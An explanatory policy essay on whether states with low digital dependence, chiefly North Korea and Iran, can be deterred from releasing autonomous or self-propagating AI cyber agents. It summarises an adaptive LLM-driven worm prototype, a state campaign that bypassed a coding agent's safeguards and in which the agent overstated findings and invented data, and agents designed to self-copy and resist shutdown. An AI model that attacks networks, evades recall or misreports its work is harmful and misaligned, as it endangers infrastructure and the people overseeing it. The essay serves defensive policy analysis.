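# Unequal digital dependence and the deterrence of autonomous cyber agents

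## What does deterring an autonomous cyber attack involve?

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by convincing them that they would lose more than they would gain. Police forces rely on it to prevent crime, and nuclear powers relied on it against each other throughout the Cold War. Governments also try to deter cyberattacks, which range from the theft of files to the destruction of machines. One way is to threaten a cyberattack in return. That threat has less force against a state whose factories, army and ministries run mostly offline, because a cyberattack would damage little that its leaders value.

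The key factor is digital dependence, which is how much a state's economy, military, government and revenue would suffer if its networks failed. A low-dependence state, of which North Korea is the standard example, would lose comparatively little. The problem has become more pressing because AI systems can now carry out much of a cyberattack by themselves. A low-dependence state could in principle release an AI system that spreads from machine to machine without human control.

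The underlying worry predates autonomous cyber agents. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye quoted two versions of it. Richard Clarke and Robert Knake had argued in 2010 that the United States should hesitate to start a large cyber war because its own networks gave an opponent so much to hit. Michael Hayden, a former head of the CIA, said that he was not really worried about catastrophic damage by China, but that he was worried about attacks by "renegade lower-tier nation-states that have nothing to lose". Hayden's idea that nothing holds back a low-dependence state is stronger and more doubtful than Clarke and Knake's idea that a dependent state holds itself back.

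### Punishment, denial, entanglement and norms

*Beyond Denial* (Siebens and Pytlak, 2025), a Stimson Center report, describes the two classical forms of deterrence. Deterrence by punishment is a threat to penalize the attacker afterwards, so that even a successful attack, such as cutting a country's internet access, could leave the attacker worse off. Deterrence by denial works by leading potential attackers to expect failure, so they have no reason to spend people and money on an attempt.

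Denial can work even when defences are imperfect. Nye counts resilience, the ability to recover quickly, as part of denial, and suggests that Japan might have calculated differently in 1941 if it had understood how well the United States would recover from Pearl Harbor. Defences that only slow an intruder also help, because attackers have limited time and money.

Nye added entanglement and norms to these two. Two countries are entangled when they depend on each other so much that a successful attack also hurts the attacker, even if nobody retaliates. Nye's example is from 2009, when the Chinese military urged its government to sell part of China's huge dollar holdings to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan. The central bank replied that the sale would cost China a lot, and the government agreed. By the same reasoning, a Chinese attack on the American power grid would damage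 an economy that China's own growth partly depends on.

Norms are shared standards, and a state that breaks them loses reputation and influence. The taboo on chemical weapons is the usual model. For cyberspace, Nye thought a taboo on attacking certain targets was more promising than a ban on certain weapons, because the same program can be used for legitimate or malicious purposes. A United Nations expert group took this approach in July 2015 by focusing on restraining attacks against civilian targets.

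The four means differ in what they demand of the victim and in how far they depend on the attacker's own networks.

| Means | What holds the attacker back | Must the victim know who attacked? | Does it depend on the attacker's networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Fear of later costs | Yes | Only where the retaliation is in kind |
| Denial | Expectation of failure | No | No |
| Entanglement | Harm the attack would do to the attacker | No | In part; trade and finance matter too |
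| Norms | Loss of reputation | To some degree | No |

An attacker's low digital dependence therefore removes one kind of punishment and weakens one form of entanglement. Nye borrows a ladder of possible responses from the analyst Martin Libicki, which runs from diplomatic and economic measures through cyber operations to physical force and finally nuclear force. Only cyber operations require the attacker to have networks worth hitting, so the defender can still use the other responses, which are known as cross-domain punishment.

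Nye concluded that entanglement probably has little effect on North Korea, and that norms restrain "rogues" less than they restrain major states. He attributed the limited effect of entanglement to the country's weak link to the world economy. A country can have few networks and a great deal of trade, or the reverse. North Korea has little of either, so the effects of its economic isolation are easily mistaken for effects of having few networks.

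### What a threat of punishment requires

Punishment requires more of the deterring state than the other three means do. The state has to know whom to punish, be able to hurt them, and convince them that it will do so if they attack but not if they hold back.

Punishing an attacker requires attribution, which means establishing who carried out the attack with enough confidence to act. Nye treats attribution as a matter of degree and names three audiences for it. The victim's government wants high confidence before it risks a wider conflict. The attacker knows its own role but cannot be sure how much the victim has found out. The public, at home and abroad, may need convincing that retaliation is just. After the 2014 attack on the film studio Sony Pictures, American officials blamed North Korea without fully disclosing how they knew, and many technical experts were sceptical. Their doubts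 eased only after a press leak suggested that the United States had access to North Korean networks, but the leak also exposed a sensitive source.

Autonomy complicates attribution. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) divides attribution into three questions: whose system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. Answering one does not settle the others. For instance, forensic traces in a stolen or copied AI system might point to the state that built it, even though a different state deployed it.

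However, a state can't easily escape legal responsibility for an attack because an autonomous agent carried it out. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) points out that under the international rules on state responsibility, the conduct of a state's own organ is the conduct of the state, whether a person or a machine performed the act. Responsibility is harder to establish when a state uses a proxy. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice required a state to have "effective control" over a group before the group's conduct could be attributed to it, and found that financing the group, equipping it and selecting its targets did not meet that standard.

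Deterrence also requires what the theorist Thomas Schelling called the power to hurt. Pijpers and Arnold (2025), in *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence*, stress his point that deterrence rests on the prospect of damage rather than on the damage itself. Low dependence matters most here, because the deterring state needs a target that the other side's leaders value and that it can reach at the right moment. This is difficult with cyber weapons even against a well-connected opponent. They stop working once the opponent fixes the flaw they exploit, and a government cannot display them as it displays missiles, as Hurel and Mott (2025) observe in *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*. An opponent with few networks presents fewer targets, though it may prize the few systems it has.

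A threat must also be credible. The opponent must believe that the deterring state has the means and the will to carry it out, and must know roughly which acts would trigger it. Siebens and Pytlak fault governments for staying vague about those triggers. States have mostly avoided saying in public which cyberattacks they would treat as armed attacks, so opponents probe until something provokes a response.

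Unequal dependence also weakens the credibility of threats made by a highly networked state. If such a state threatens a cyber exchange, its opponent may doubt that it would follow through, because it has more to lose than the opponent does. The opponent's government is not always united either. Nye notes that Iran's Revolutionary Guards and its foreign ministry may have quite different ideas of an acceptable risk.

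The last condition gets less attention. Pijpers and Arnold list reassurance among the core tenets of deterrence, since a state that misreads defensive intentions may escalate out of fear. Reassurance also matters because a threat encourages restraint only if restraint avoids the punishment. A government that expects the same sanctions or air strikes whatever it does has little to gain from holding back. Convincing a country already under heavy sanctions that restraint will spare it punishment may be harder than acquiring the power to hurt it.

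### Directing an agent and releasing one

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) defines a worm as malicious software that can spread between computers without the attacker having to break into each one separately. Its two main cases date from 2017. WannaCry did roughly $1 billion of damage by the paper's estimate, and stopped after seven hours only because its code happened to contain a kill switch. NotPetya, a Russian attack on Ukraine, did roughly $10 billion of damage. Its makers had designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine, but it still caused severe harm around the world. Each worm ran the same instructions on every machine it reached and could not adapt.

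An autonomous cyber agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a cyber operation over many steps without continuous human direction. It does not have to spread, and may work from a single server against a single target. A self-propagating AI tool is a worm that uses an AI model to choose how to attack each new machine, so fixing the flaw that let it into one machine will not necessarily stop it from getting into others.

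The state's control over the agent varies a good deal. In a campaign that the AI company Anthropic reported in November 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding agent against roughly thirty targets and automated 80 to 90 percent of the work, according to Just Security, an online forum on law and security policy. People had chosen to run the operation and could have ended it.

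Releasing an agent is different because the state may have no way to call it back. Nayak and colleagues rate how easily a system can be stopped as part of a wider measure of human control. A system scores 0 if it cannot be aborted, 0.5 if aborting it requires a communication channel that might be unavailable, and 1 if a designated operator can stop it at any time. They give Stuxnet, the worm that wrecked Iranian nuclear centrifuges around 2010, 0.29 on the wider measure, though they describe their scores as illustrative.

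Recalling an autonomous cyber agent might fail mainly because the agent can copy itself. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, describe an agent that places copies of itself on many networks, splits its model across machines in different countries and stores each part more than once. No single seizure of hardware would disable it, and defenders could not be sure they had found every fragment. They concede that slow and unreliable connections would hamper such a system, and they expected it to arrive a few years after the underlying capabilities. A state can also lose control of an agent without meaning to. Just Security lists three ways this can happen: the agent pursues aims its operators did not intend, an adversary takes it over, or several agents interact in ways nobody planned.

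Theorists distinguish deterrence from compellence, which means making an opponent take some action, such as halting an attack already under way. If a state is still directing an agent, the victim can try to compel it to stop by promising to ease the pressure once the attack ends. A state that can no longer recall its agent cannot accept that bargain and can at most help with the clean-up. Any deterrent effect of punishment must therefore come before the state releases the agent.

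Dubber and Lazar see a danger that a government might lose control of an autonomous cyber agent, but they think governments could still want one for automatic retaliation. The agent could serve as a "cyber dead hand" that strikes back without human input if an enemy kills the leadership or cuts the country off from the internet. They expect this to appeal most to smaller powers that cannot afford a nuclear arsenal. North Korea, which already has nuclear weapons, would have less need of such an agent.

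The risk of blowback weighs against that appeal. Blowback is damage from a cyber weapon to the state that released it or to that state's allies. Like entanglement, it makes an attacker hurt itself, but it does so more directly, when the software reaches machines that the attacker or its allies rely on, rather than through economic ties between attacker and victim. Low digital dependence reduces a state's own exposure to blowback but doesn't protect its allies.

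### Whether deterrence is the right frame

Scholars disagree about whether deterrence can work in cyberspace. Pijpers and Arnold, drawing on a review by Max Smeets and Herbert Lin, describe three camps. Some writers think cyber deterrence succeeds or fails much as deterrence does on land or at sea. Nye and others think it faces special difficulties that a mix of means can ease. Sceptics, including Libicki, Jon Lindsay and Erik Gartzke, think traditional deterrence is out of reach. Richard Harknett disputed Nye's article in an exchange in the same journal, *Is Deterrence Possible in Cyberspace?* (Harknett and Nye, 2017). Harknett is a leading advocate of persistent engagement, the view that states should contest their rivals' operations continuously instead of waiting to punish them. In *The End of Cyber-Anarchy?* (2022), Nye called the sceptics' conclusion simplistic and still held that deterrence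 works in cyberspace, though differently from nuclear deterrence.

The evidence is unlikely to settle this dispute soon, because successful deterrence leaves no attack to observe. But the dispute is narrower than it looks. Hurel and Mott report that even supporters of persistent engagement accept ordinary deterrence for cyber operations as harmful as an armed attack, to which the victim could lawfully respond with conventional force. They object to relying on it for the constant spying and minor disruption below that level. A self-propagating tool that shut down hospitals or a power grid could well fall above that level, while an agent that quietly stole files would fall below it.

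### Three claims about low-dependence states

People who worry about low-dependence states often make three claims at once, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that states that depend less on digital networks are harder to punish with a cyber attack in return. This is close to true by definition for a country as a whole, but the particular networks its leaders care about may still be within reach.

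A broader claim is that states with low digital dependence are harder to deter overall. This holds only if nothing else makes up for the weaker threat of cyber retaliation, including sanctions, prosecution, military force, better defences and the anger of an ally whose own networks suffer. The claim also compares states, so repeated attacks by North Korea do not prove it. Russia is far more networked than North Korea, but it still released the NotPetya malware.

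The claim with the most serious consequences is that such states make crises unstable. A crisis is stable when neither side gains by striking first. Nye describes the argument that cyber weapons undermine this stability by rewarding whoever moves early, as railway timetables are said to have done in 1914. He doubts the analogy because a victim can often repair the damage and need not retaliate by cyber means.

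A state that attacks steadily at a low level and gains nothing from acting quickly can be hard to deter, but it does not necessarily make crises unstable. The more dependent side's fears can also make a crisis unstable. If a government expects its opponent to release an agent that cannot be recalled, it has a reason to strike before the release, even if the opponent had no such plan.

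## What can self-propagating AI tools do, and which states could release one?

How seriously a government should take the danger of such a release depends on whether its opponent could build the tool. Conventional worms are a useful starting point, because they were once common and then nearly disappeared. Halstead and Righetti examined the researcher Tom Johansmeyer's dataset of costly cyberattacks, which includes 17 worms. Thirteen appeared between 1999 and 2004, two more in 2007 and 2008, and then none until WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017.

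Lone hackers probably wrote many of the early worms, and some took little effort. ILOVEYOU, which spread by email to roughly 50 million machines in 2000, took an estimated two person-weeks to write. Better security then made it much harder to write a successful worm. Most early worms needed someone to open an email attachment, so they became less effective when Microsoft introduced email filtering in 2003. That year the company also began issuing security fixes (patches) on a regular schedule. In 2004 it changed the default settings of Windows XP, and the share of users with up-to-date machines rose from 5 to 90 percent. Halstead and Righetti distrust the dataset's damage figures, but they think the decline in worms is real.

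### The elite exploit as a bottleneck

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Halstead and Righetti call an exploit "elite" if it works without the victim clicking or opening anything, lets the attacker remotely run any code on the machine, gives administrator-level control or higher, and works against more than 10 million systems. A worm with such an exploit can spread without help from users and can destroy backups as well as files.

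They argue that the need for elite exploits is the main obstacle to a destructive worm today, and their best evidence is the leak of EternalBlue. The US National Security Agency reportedly spent nearly a year developing this exploit, which worked on about 400 million Windows machines until Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017. A group called the Shadow Brokers published it on 14 April, when many users had not yet installed the patch. North Korea's WannaCry used it four weeks later, and Russia's NotPetya did so at the end of June.

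North Korea may have had no elite exploits of its own in this episode, or it may have been saving them for espionage, since a worm exposes its exploit to defenders, who then patch the flaw. Halstead and Righetti are unsure which explanation is right, though they think Russia could probably make its own elite exploits and that North Korea is less likely to be able to. Either way, such exploits are scarce even for states. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for one, and an attacker today would probably have to chain three or four to match what EternalBlue did alone.

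A worm's other parts take some skill too. State hackers wrote WannaCry, yet its code contained many errors. In the weeks after EternalBlue leaked, anyone could download it and many machines were still vulnerable, but no lone hacker launched a worm as damaging as WannaCry.

### How much damage AI might add

To estimate what AI would change, Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They asked respondents to imagine that anyone could download an AI model without safeguards, and that with its help a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, could produce an elite exploit in three months. Eight experts and 13 superforecasters took part in the first round, and four experts and 13 superforecasters in the second.

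Under this scenario, the median expert put the chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41 percent, about three and a half times the estimate without it. The median superforecaster's estimate tripled to 15 percent. Expected yearly damage from all such worms rose from about $15 billion to $67 billion among the experts, and from $10 billion to $33 billion among the superforecasters.

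Halstead and Righetti found the starting figures implausibly high, because losses since 2009 appear to have been around $1 billion a year. Their own model multiplies attackers' capability and willingness by the likely damage and gives an increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Because there were so few respondents, even that range indicates only the order of magnitude. The totals cover every kind of attacker, and respondents disagreed about which kind would do the most harm, so the totals can't be used to estimate how much AI would add to the danger from North Korea or Iran in particular.

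The survey also predates Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026 and which is much better at hacking than earlier models. Respondents answered between July 2025 and January 2026, when AI models were good at finding flaws but poor at turning them into working exploits. On one set of flaws in the Firefox browser, an earlier Anthropic model produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181.

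The median expert had expected the imagined advance in 2031 or 2032, and the median superforecaster in 2029 or 2030. Halstead and Righetti, who report both sets of dates, now consider those forecasts conservative. They did not think AI had reached that level when they wrote, partly because Anthropic had not released a version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards and partly because none of the exploits Anthropic had described met all four of their conditions. They could not rule out that a freely available model as capable as Mythos would reach that level.

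### The Toronto worm

Halstead and Righetti left worms that adapt after release out of their estimates, but they noted that such worms might do severe harm without elite exploits. In June 2026 Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, a team led from the University of Toronto, described a working prototype in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They reported that it spread through an isolated virtual network of Linux and Windows machines and smaller connected devices. The network had weaknesses common in companies, such as reused passwords and unpatched, publicly known flaws, and the prototype did not need any previously unknown flaws.

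On each machine it reached, the worm used a language model to look for weaknesses, choose an attack and copy itself onward. It took over half the network in about five days. This is slow for a worm because each new target required hundreds of model calls. WannaCry, by comparison, did its encrypting within seven hours. The slower pace gives defenders more time, but Guan and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as hardware and models improve.

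The source of the worm's computing power matters more for a poor or sanctioned state, because the victims' own machines supplied it. The worm ran on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and operate privately, so no AI company could cut the attacker off. The model was small enough to run on a single graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI systems. Each captured machine with such a chip could run the model for weaker devices, such as cameras, that could not run it themselves. Each further attack therefore cost the attacker almost nothing. A government that could not buy or power a large data centre could still, in principle, run a large campaign this way.

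The laboratory experiment leaves much unproven. The team used what it calls a worst-case flat network, with no barriers between groups of machines, and says that even basic internal barriers would have greatly limited the spread. It deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, and the prototype left consistent traces that monitoring software could look for. A state would presumably add concealment, but the experiment does not show how well that would work against defenders actively hunting for the worm. It also does not show that a worm could find enough suitable chips to keep spreading across the open internet, or that its makers could confine it to one country.

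The prototype weakens the case that every worm needs elite exploits. A worm that spreads worldwide within hours probably still needs them, but a slower one that spreads through poorly maintained networks, such as those of many hospitals and local utilities, may need only known flaws and a capable model. This makes the delay between publishing a patch and installing it more dangerous. The Toronto prototype could exploit a newly published flaw within hours, whereas Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that a patch for widely used software takes between two weeks and three months to reach 90 percent of the machines that need it.

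### Agents in real and simulated attacks

States have already used AI agents against real targets. According to *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 appears to be the first publicly known case of AI carrying out multi-step attacks on well-defended targets largely by itself. Human operators still chose the targets, reviewed what the agent found and approved the next steps.

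The operators built their system around Anthropic's coding agent, using mostly commercial or open-source components, and bypassed the agent's safeguards. They relied on ordinary security lapses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. The agent sometimes overstated its findings or invented data, which made more work for its supervisors. The operation's effect is unknown, according to IAPS. The campaign shows that a state will hand most of an intrusion to an AI system, but this system had close supervision and a list of chosen targets, and a self-propagating tool would have neither.

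At the beginning of 2026, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without human supervision, TechInformed reported. The systems lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. Within months, tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute made that finding out of date.

The institute uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Its study *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges, one simulating a 32-step attack on a company network and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. In April 2026 an early version of Mythos completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview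 shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a later version completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial attack in three of ten. Both ranges were small and undefended, and the models started with access to the network.

The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that the two OpenAI models had solved the range without human help in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and that its fastest run took 5 hours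 and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

The speed of progress surprised the institute, according to AFP's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (Geo News, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

A real attack would have been harder. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Breaking into one network is also a different task from spreading across thousands.

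Results on real software are more mixed. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested whether GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol could find and exploit unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top tier. Irregular also calls that tier "Elite", but the category is its own and has no direct link to Halstead and Righetti's four conditions. Still, the result suggests that the most difficult exploit work was beyond GPT-6 Astra in this test.

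### Which states, and when?

Some specialists, writing in Just Security, call the systems that would worry governments most "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents". Such an agent could run complex attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. Besides hacking, it would have to find its own computing power and money, coordinate its copies and avoid being shut down. The most capable states would probably have them first, and criminal groups and less capable states would follow as the components became cheaper.

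A simple projection made in March 2026 estimated that the first of these agents would appear between 2028 and 2030. It assumed that the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert, would keep doubling every eight months. The AI Security Institute had estimated that rate in November 2025, but by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than the faster trend predicted.

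At the old rate, the start of 2028 was nearly three doublings away from March 2026, and the end of 2030 about seven. At the revised rate of 4.7 months per doubling, the same progress would come between spring 2027 and early 2029. This only extrapolates the trend, and the longest task behind it takes an expert 12 hours, far short of a campaign lasting months. The December tests suggest that the hacking part of the forecast was too cautious. They provide much less evidence about whether an agent could support itself and stay hidden for weeks, and the Toronto prototype demonstrated only one part of that, using stolen computing power.

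In Halstead and Righetti's scheme, North Korea and Iran are second-tier attackers, able to put about 100 people and $10 million into one operation. The top tier, which includes the United States, China and Russia, can put in the equivalent of 1,000 specialists and up to $1 billion. In the second round of the survey, respondents estimated how likely it was that an attacker in each tier could already do the two main parts of the work within a year. The table shows their median answers beside Halstead and Righetti's estimates.

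| Attacker | Task | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten experienced hackers | Elite exploit | 6% | 1% | 25% |
| | Rest of the worm | 33% | 5% | 50% |
| Second-tier state, such as North Korea or Iran | Elite exploit | 33% | 27% | 70% |
| | Rest of the worm | 100% | 55% | 95% |
| Top-tier state | Elite exploit | 95% | 94% | 95% |
| | Rest of the worm | 100% | 98% | 99% |

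Second-tier states could probably build everything except the exploit, so AI that supplies exploits would help them more than it would help top-tier states, which can already produce their own. The four experts disagreed about whether a second-tier state could produce an elite exploit now, with some putting the chance at 1 to 5 percent and others above 50 percent. Halstead and Righetti know of no case in which North Korea used a previously unknown exploit of this class.

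Neither country would need its own AI laboratory. The 2025 campaign showed that a state can misuse a commercial service, although the company running it may notice, as Anthropic did. An open-weight model avoids that risk, and whoever runs it can remove its safeguards. The AI Security Institute found that a leading open-weight model trailed the best models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. If that gap holds, open-weight models could match the December results by about mid-2027. A state could also steal a company's model, which worried several survey respondents.

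Iran is using AI more in its cyber operations, and *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict*, an analysis by the security company Recorded Future, predicts that this will increase the threat to Western and regional infrastructure. This use of AI is still far short of releasing a self-propagating tool.

Both countries may already be able to build a crude version of such a tool, one that is slow and depends on known flaws. The Toronto team built its prototype from a small, free model, and Halstead and Righetti think both states could almost certainly write a worm once they had an exploit. A tool that could defeat well-defended networks and survive for months is harder to build, and the top-tier states will probably have one first. Halstead and Righetti put the yearly chance that any second-tier state able to launch a destructive worm would do so at only 2 to 5 percent.

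## How much do North Korea and Iran depend on networks?

Whether a government would release an autonomous cyber agent depends partly on what it could lose to a retaliatory cyberattack. Its civilian economy may need networks to move money and fuel, and its army may need them to find targets and pass on orders. The government may use networks to watch its population and to earn part of its income. It may also rely on the networks of a patron, a stronger state that it depends on for trade, networks or protection.

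A country can depend heavily on networks in one of these ways and only a little in another. For example, a country whose shops take only cash can still pay for weapons with money stolen online. Another country's army might coordinate by radio even though many of its people bank online.

### Attempts to measure dependence

Clarke and Knake made an early attempt to measure dependence on networks in their 2010 book *Cyber War*. They gave five countries between one and nine points each for offence, defence and low dependence, so a high dependence score means that a country depends little on networks.

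| Country | Offence | Defence | Low dependence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 2 | 7 | 9 | 18 |
| Russia | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 |
| China | 5 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Iran | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| United States | 8 | 1 | 2 | 11 |

North Korea came first in Clarke and Knake's ranking despite having the weakest offence of the five. According to *Rezension*, Stingeder's (2015) review of their book, they reasoned that North Korea could cut its few internet links more easily than China could, and that so few of its systems relied on the internet that even a massive electronic attack would do practically no damage. They gave Iran the same dependence score as Russia, so even on their scale Iran was much more dependent than North Korea.

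Adding the three columns gives isolation the same weight as attacking skill, which is hard to justify. This scoring led Foreign Policy's *Cyber Fail* to introduce North Korea as the world's leading cyberpower while acknowledging that its attacking abilities were modest. The scores are also judgements rather than measurements, and they are old. North Korea's 2 for offence predates both the Sony attack and WannaCry. The dependence score covers the systems that a country runs on the internet, but not the money that its government makes online.

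The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider looked at armed forces instead. In CNAS's *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (2016), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, she divided states into three categories according to how their militaries fight:

- **Digitally independent** militaries use almost no digital technology in conventional war. Their weapons generally work without a wider network, and their orders travel by fixed cable, radio or analogue satellite relay. They offer an attacker few useful cyber targets, but they struggle to coordinate scattered or moving forces.
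- **Digitally enabled** militaries fight better with networks but can fight without them. A radar station might receive targets over a data link, for example, and go back to finding its own if the link fails.
- **Digitally dependent** militaries have not kept the means to fight offline.

Schneider named Cuba and Zimbabwe as examples of states still using Cold War analogue equipment. She put most states in the "enabled" category, from highly proficient militaries such as Japan's to emerging ones such as Iran's. She considered few if any states fully dependent, though the United States, Britain and increasingly China were moving that way. She argued that dependence gives both sides a reason to strike first.

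Schneider uses air defence to explain why armies accept the risk of digital dependence. The makers of a digital upgrade to the SA-3, a Soviet-designed anti-aircraft missile, advertised a kill probability of 0.72 to 0.99, compared with 0.5 for the analogue version. The upgrade also exposed the radar's software and network links to attack. Schneider observed that states had mostly stayed digitally independent because they lacked money or a pressing need to modernise, and seldom as a deliberate defence. A poor state may therefore become more dependent when it can afford better weapons.

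A single label for a whole military can hide large differences in how much its forces depend on networks. According to the Cato Institute, the United States used cyber operations before 2017 against the command, telemetry and guidance systems involved in North Korean missile tests. The operations did not halt the missile programme, but they suggest that the forces North Korea's leaders value most offer more digital targets than its ageing tanks and artillery.

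Newer indexes mostly measure cyber power. Breaking Defense (2021) reported that the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, assessed 15 countries in seven categories, including "cyber empowerment and dependence". That category combines the advantages of being well connected with the exposure it brings, and the assessment was qualitative, so it gives no separate figure for dependence. The IISS put North Korea in the lowest of its three tiers, alongside Indonesia and Malaysia, but other experts told NK News that this underrated the country's hackers.

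*NCPI 2020*, an index from Harvard's Belfer Center, ranked 30 countries by how many national goals they pursue through cyber means and how capable they are of achieving them. The ranking does not measure what a country would lose in an attack. None of these schemes estimates how much income a government would lose if networks failed, or how far it relies on another state's networks.

### North Korea's few connections

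North Korea has only about a thousand internet addresses of its own. Its traffic reaches the outside world through two foreign companies, China Unicom and, since October 2017, Russia's TransTeleCom. Most North Koreans who go online use a domestic network, usually called Kwangmyong, which does not connect to the global internet. The government lets only a small number of people onto the global internet, mainly senior officials and those whose work requires it.

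Clarke and Knake described North Korean units with hundreds of hackers, many of whom worked from China because there was almost no internet at home, according to the blogger Alice Friedemann's notes on their book. An attack on North Korea's own connection would leave hackers working abroad online.

Several outages give some idea of how much disconnection harms North Korea. In late 2014, during the dispute over the Sony attack, the country lost its whole internet connection for hours. The United States had promised a proportional response to the attack but never officially took responsibility for the outage. Reddy (2024) recounts in *Why a private US citizen decided to take down North Korea's internet* how a single private American citizen took the country offline again in January 2022.

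North Korea's most recent large outage began on 20 October 2026. Over 32 hours, it hit more than 40 official sites, including those of the foreign ministry and the state news agency, according to AsiaOne's *North Korean internet was hit by DDoS cyberattack, network monitoring firm says* (2026). The monitoring company Kentik saw waves of traffic arrive at the same moment from countries including Vietnam and Venezuela. It concluded that someone had flooded the network on purpose but could not tell who.

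The outages did little visible harm. Reddy (2026), in *Nearly all North Korean websites go offline in mysterious outage*, described the loss as one for people outside the country, who could no longer read North Korean state media. There were no reports of factories stopping or of the army losing contact with its units. But foreigners can see little of what happens inside the country, and the outages were short. They also affected only the link to the outside, so they don't show what an attack on the domestic network or on military systems would do.

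A reported American operation in 2017 targeted something the leadership valued more, its hackers' internet access. According to the Washington Post, US Cyber Command flooded the computer servers of the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency, with traffic to keep the hackers offline. The operation had temporary effects and destroyed nothing. One American official told the newspaper that some of the hackers had complained that losing access interfered with their work. TransTeleCom began carrying North Korean traffic at about the time the operation was due to end, which gave the country a second connection to the internet.

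Isolation has helped protect North Korea from a more ambitious attack. Around 2010, the United States tried to sabotage its nuclear programme with a variant of Stuxnet that would activate on machines with Korean-language settings. The attempt failed because of the country's "utter secrecy" and the extreme isolation of its communications, according to the Benton Institute's *A US cyberattack on North Korea failed*. It is unclear how much isolation contributed, since secrecy alone can keep an attacker from knowing which machines to target.

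### The income that outages do not interrupt

North Korea's government depends heavily on networks for money. Its hackers steal enough cryptocurrency to make theft an important source of state income. In *From Lazarus to Leviathan*, Lee writes that state-sponsored cyber operations have become central to the regime's survival.

North Korea also sends thousands of computer programmers abroad, mostly to China and Russia, where they use false identities to get remote jobs with foreign companies and pass much of their pay to the state. A United Nations panel of experts estimated in 2024 that these workers earned between $250 million and $600 million a year.

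North Korea earns this income mostly over networks that belong to other people. The thieves need cryptocurrency exchanges that hold enough money to be worth stealing, and brokers and banks willing to turn the proceeds into ordinary currency. The programmers need freelance job sites, video calls and payment services. North Korea could lose its national connection for a week without losing much of this income if its people abroad kept working. A long failure of the world's cryptocurrency exchanges would hurt the country even if its own computers still worked.

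North Korea also depends on two carriers. China and Russia could each close a route that North Korea cannot easily replace, and China also hosts many North Korean workers. An outside attacker has less influence, because damaging the Chinese networks that North Korea uses would mean attacking China.

North Korea's civilian economy therefore fits the low-dependence label well, and most of its army probably does too. The label is misleading for the state's finances. A defender would find few targets inside the country, but its leaders have a good deal to lose on networks elsewhere.

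### Iran's domestic network and its shutdowns

Iran has around 92 million people and is far more connected than North Korea, with online banks, ride-hailing services and a large trade through social media. Its government has spent more than a decade building the National Information Network, a domestic system meant to keep banks, government services and Iranian apps working when the global internet is cut. Riboua's *What Iran's Digital Blackout Reveals About Cyber Power* interprets the network as part of a strategy to control information and make Iran less vulnerable to sanctions, surveillance and unrest.

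Iran's government has cut the country off from the global internet three times since mid-2025. During the twelve-day war with Israel in June 2025, it blocked nearly all international traffic for several days, and the internet company Cloudflare measured traffic about 97 percent below the level of a week earlier. A government spokeswoman said the cut was partly defensive, citing cyberattacks on banks and a cryptocurrency exchange and saying that enemy drones were controlled over the internet.

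The second shutdown began on 8 January 2026 amid nationwide protests and was in its third week when Riboua wrote. She says it crippled communications and basic services and concealed a crackdown that killed thousands. Protection from foreign hackers was at most a minor reason for this shutdown.

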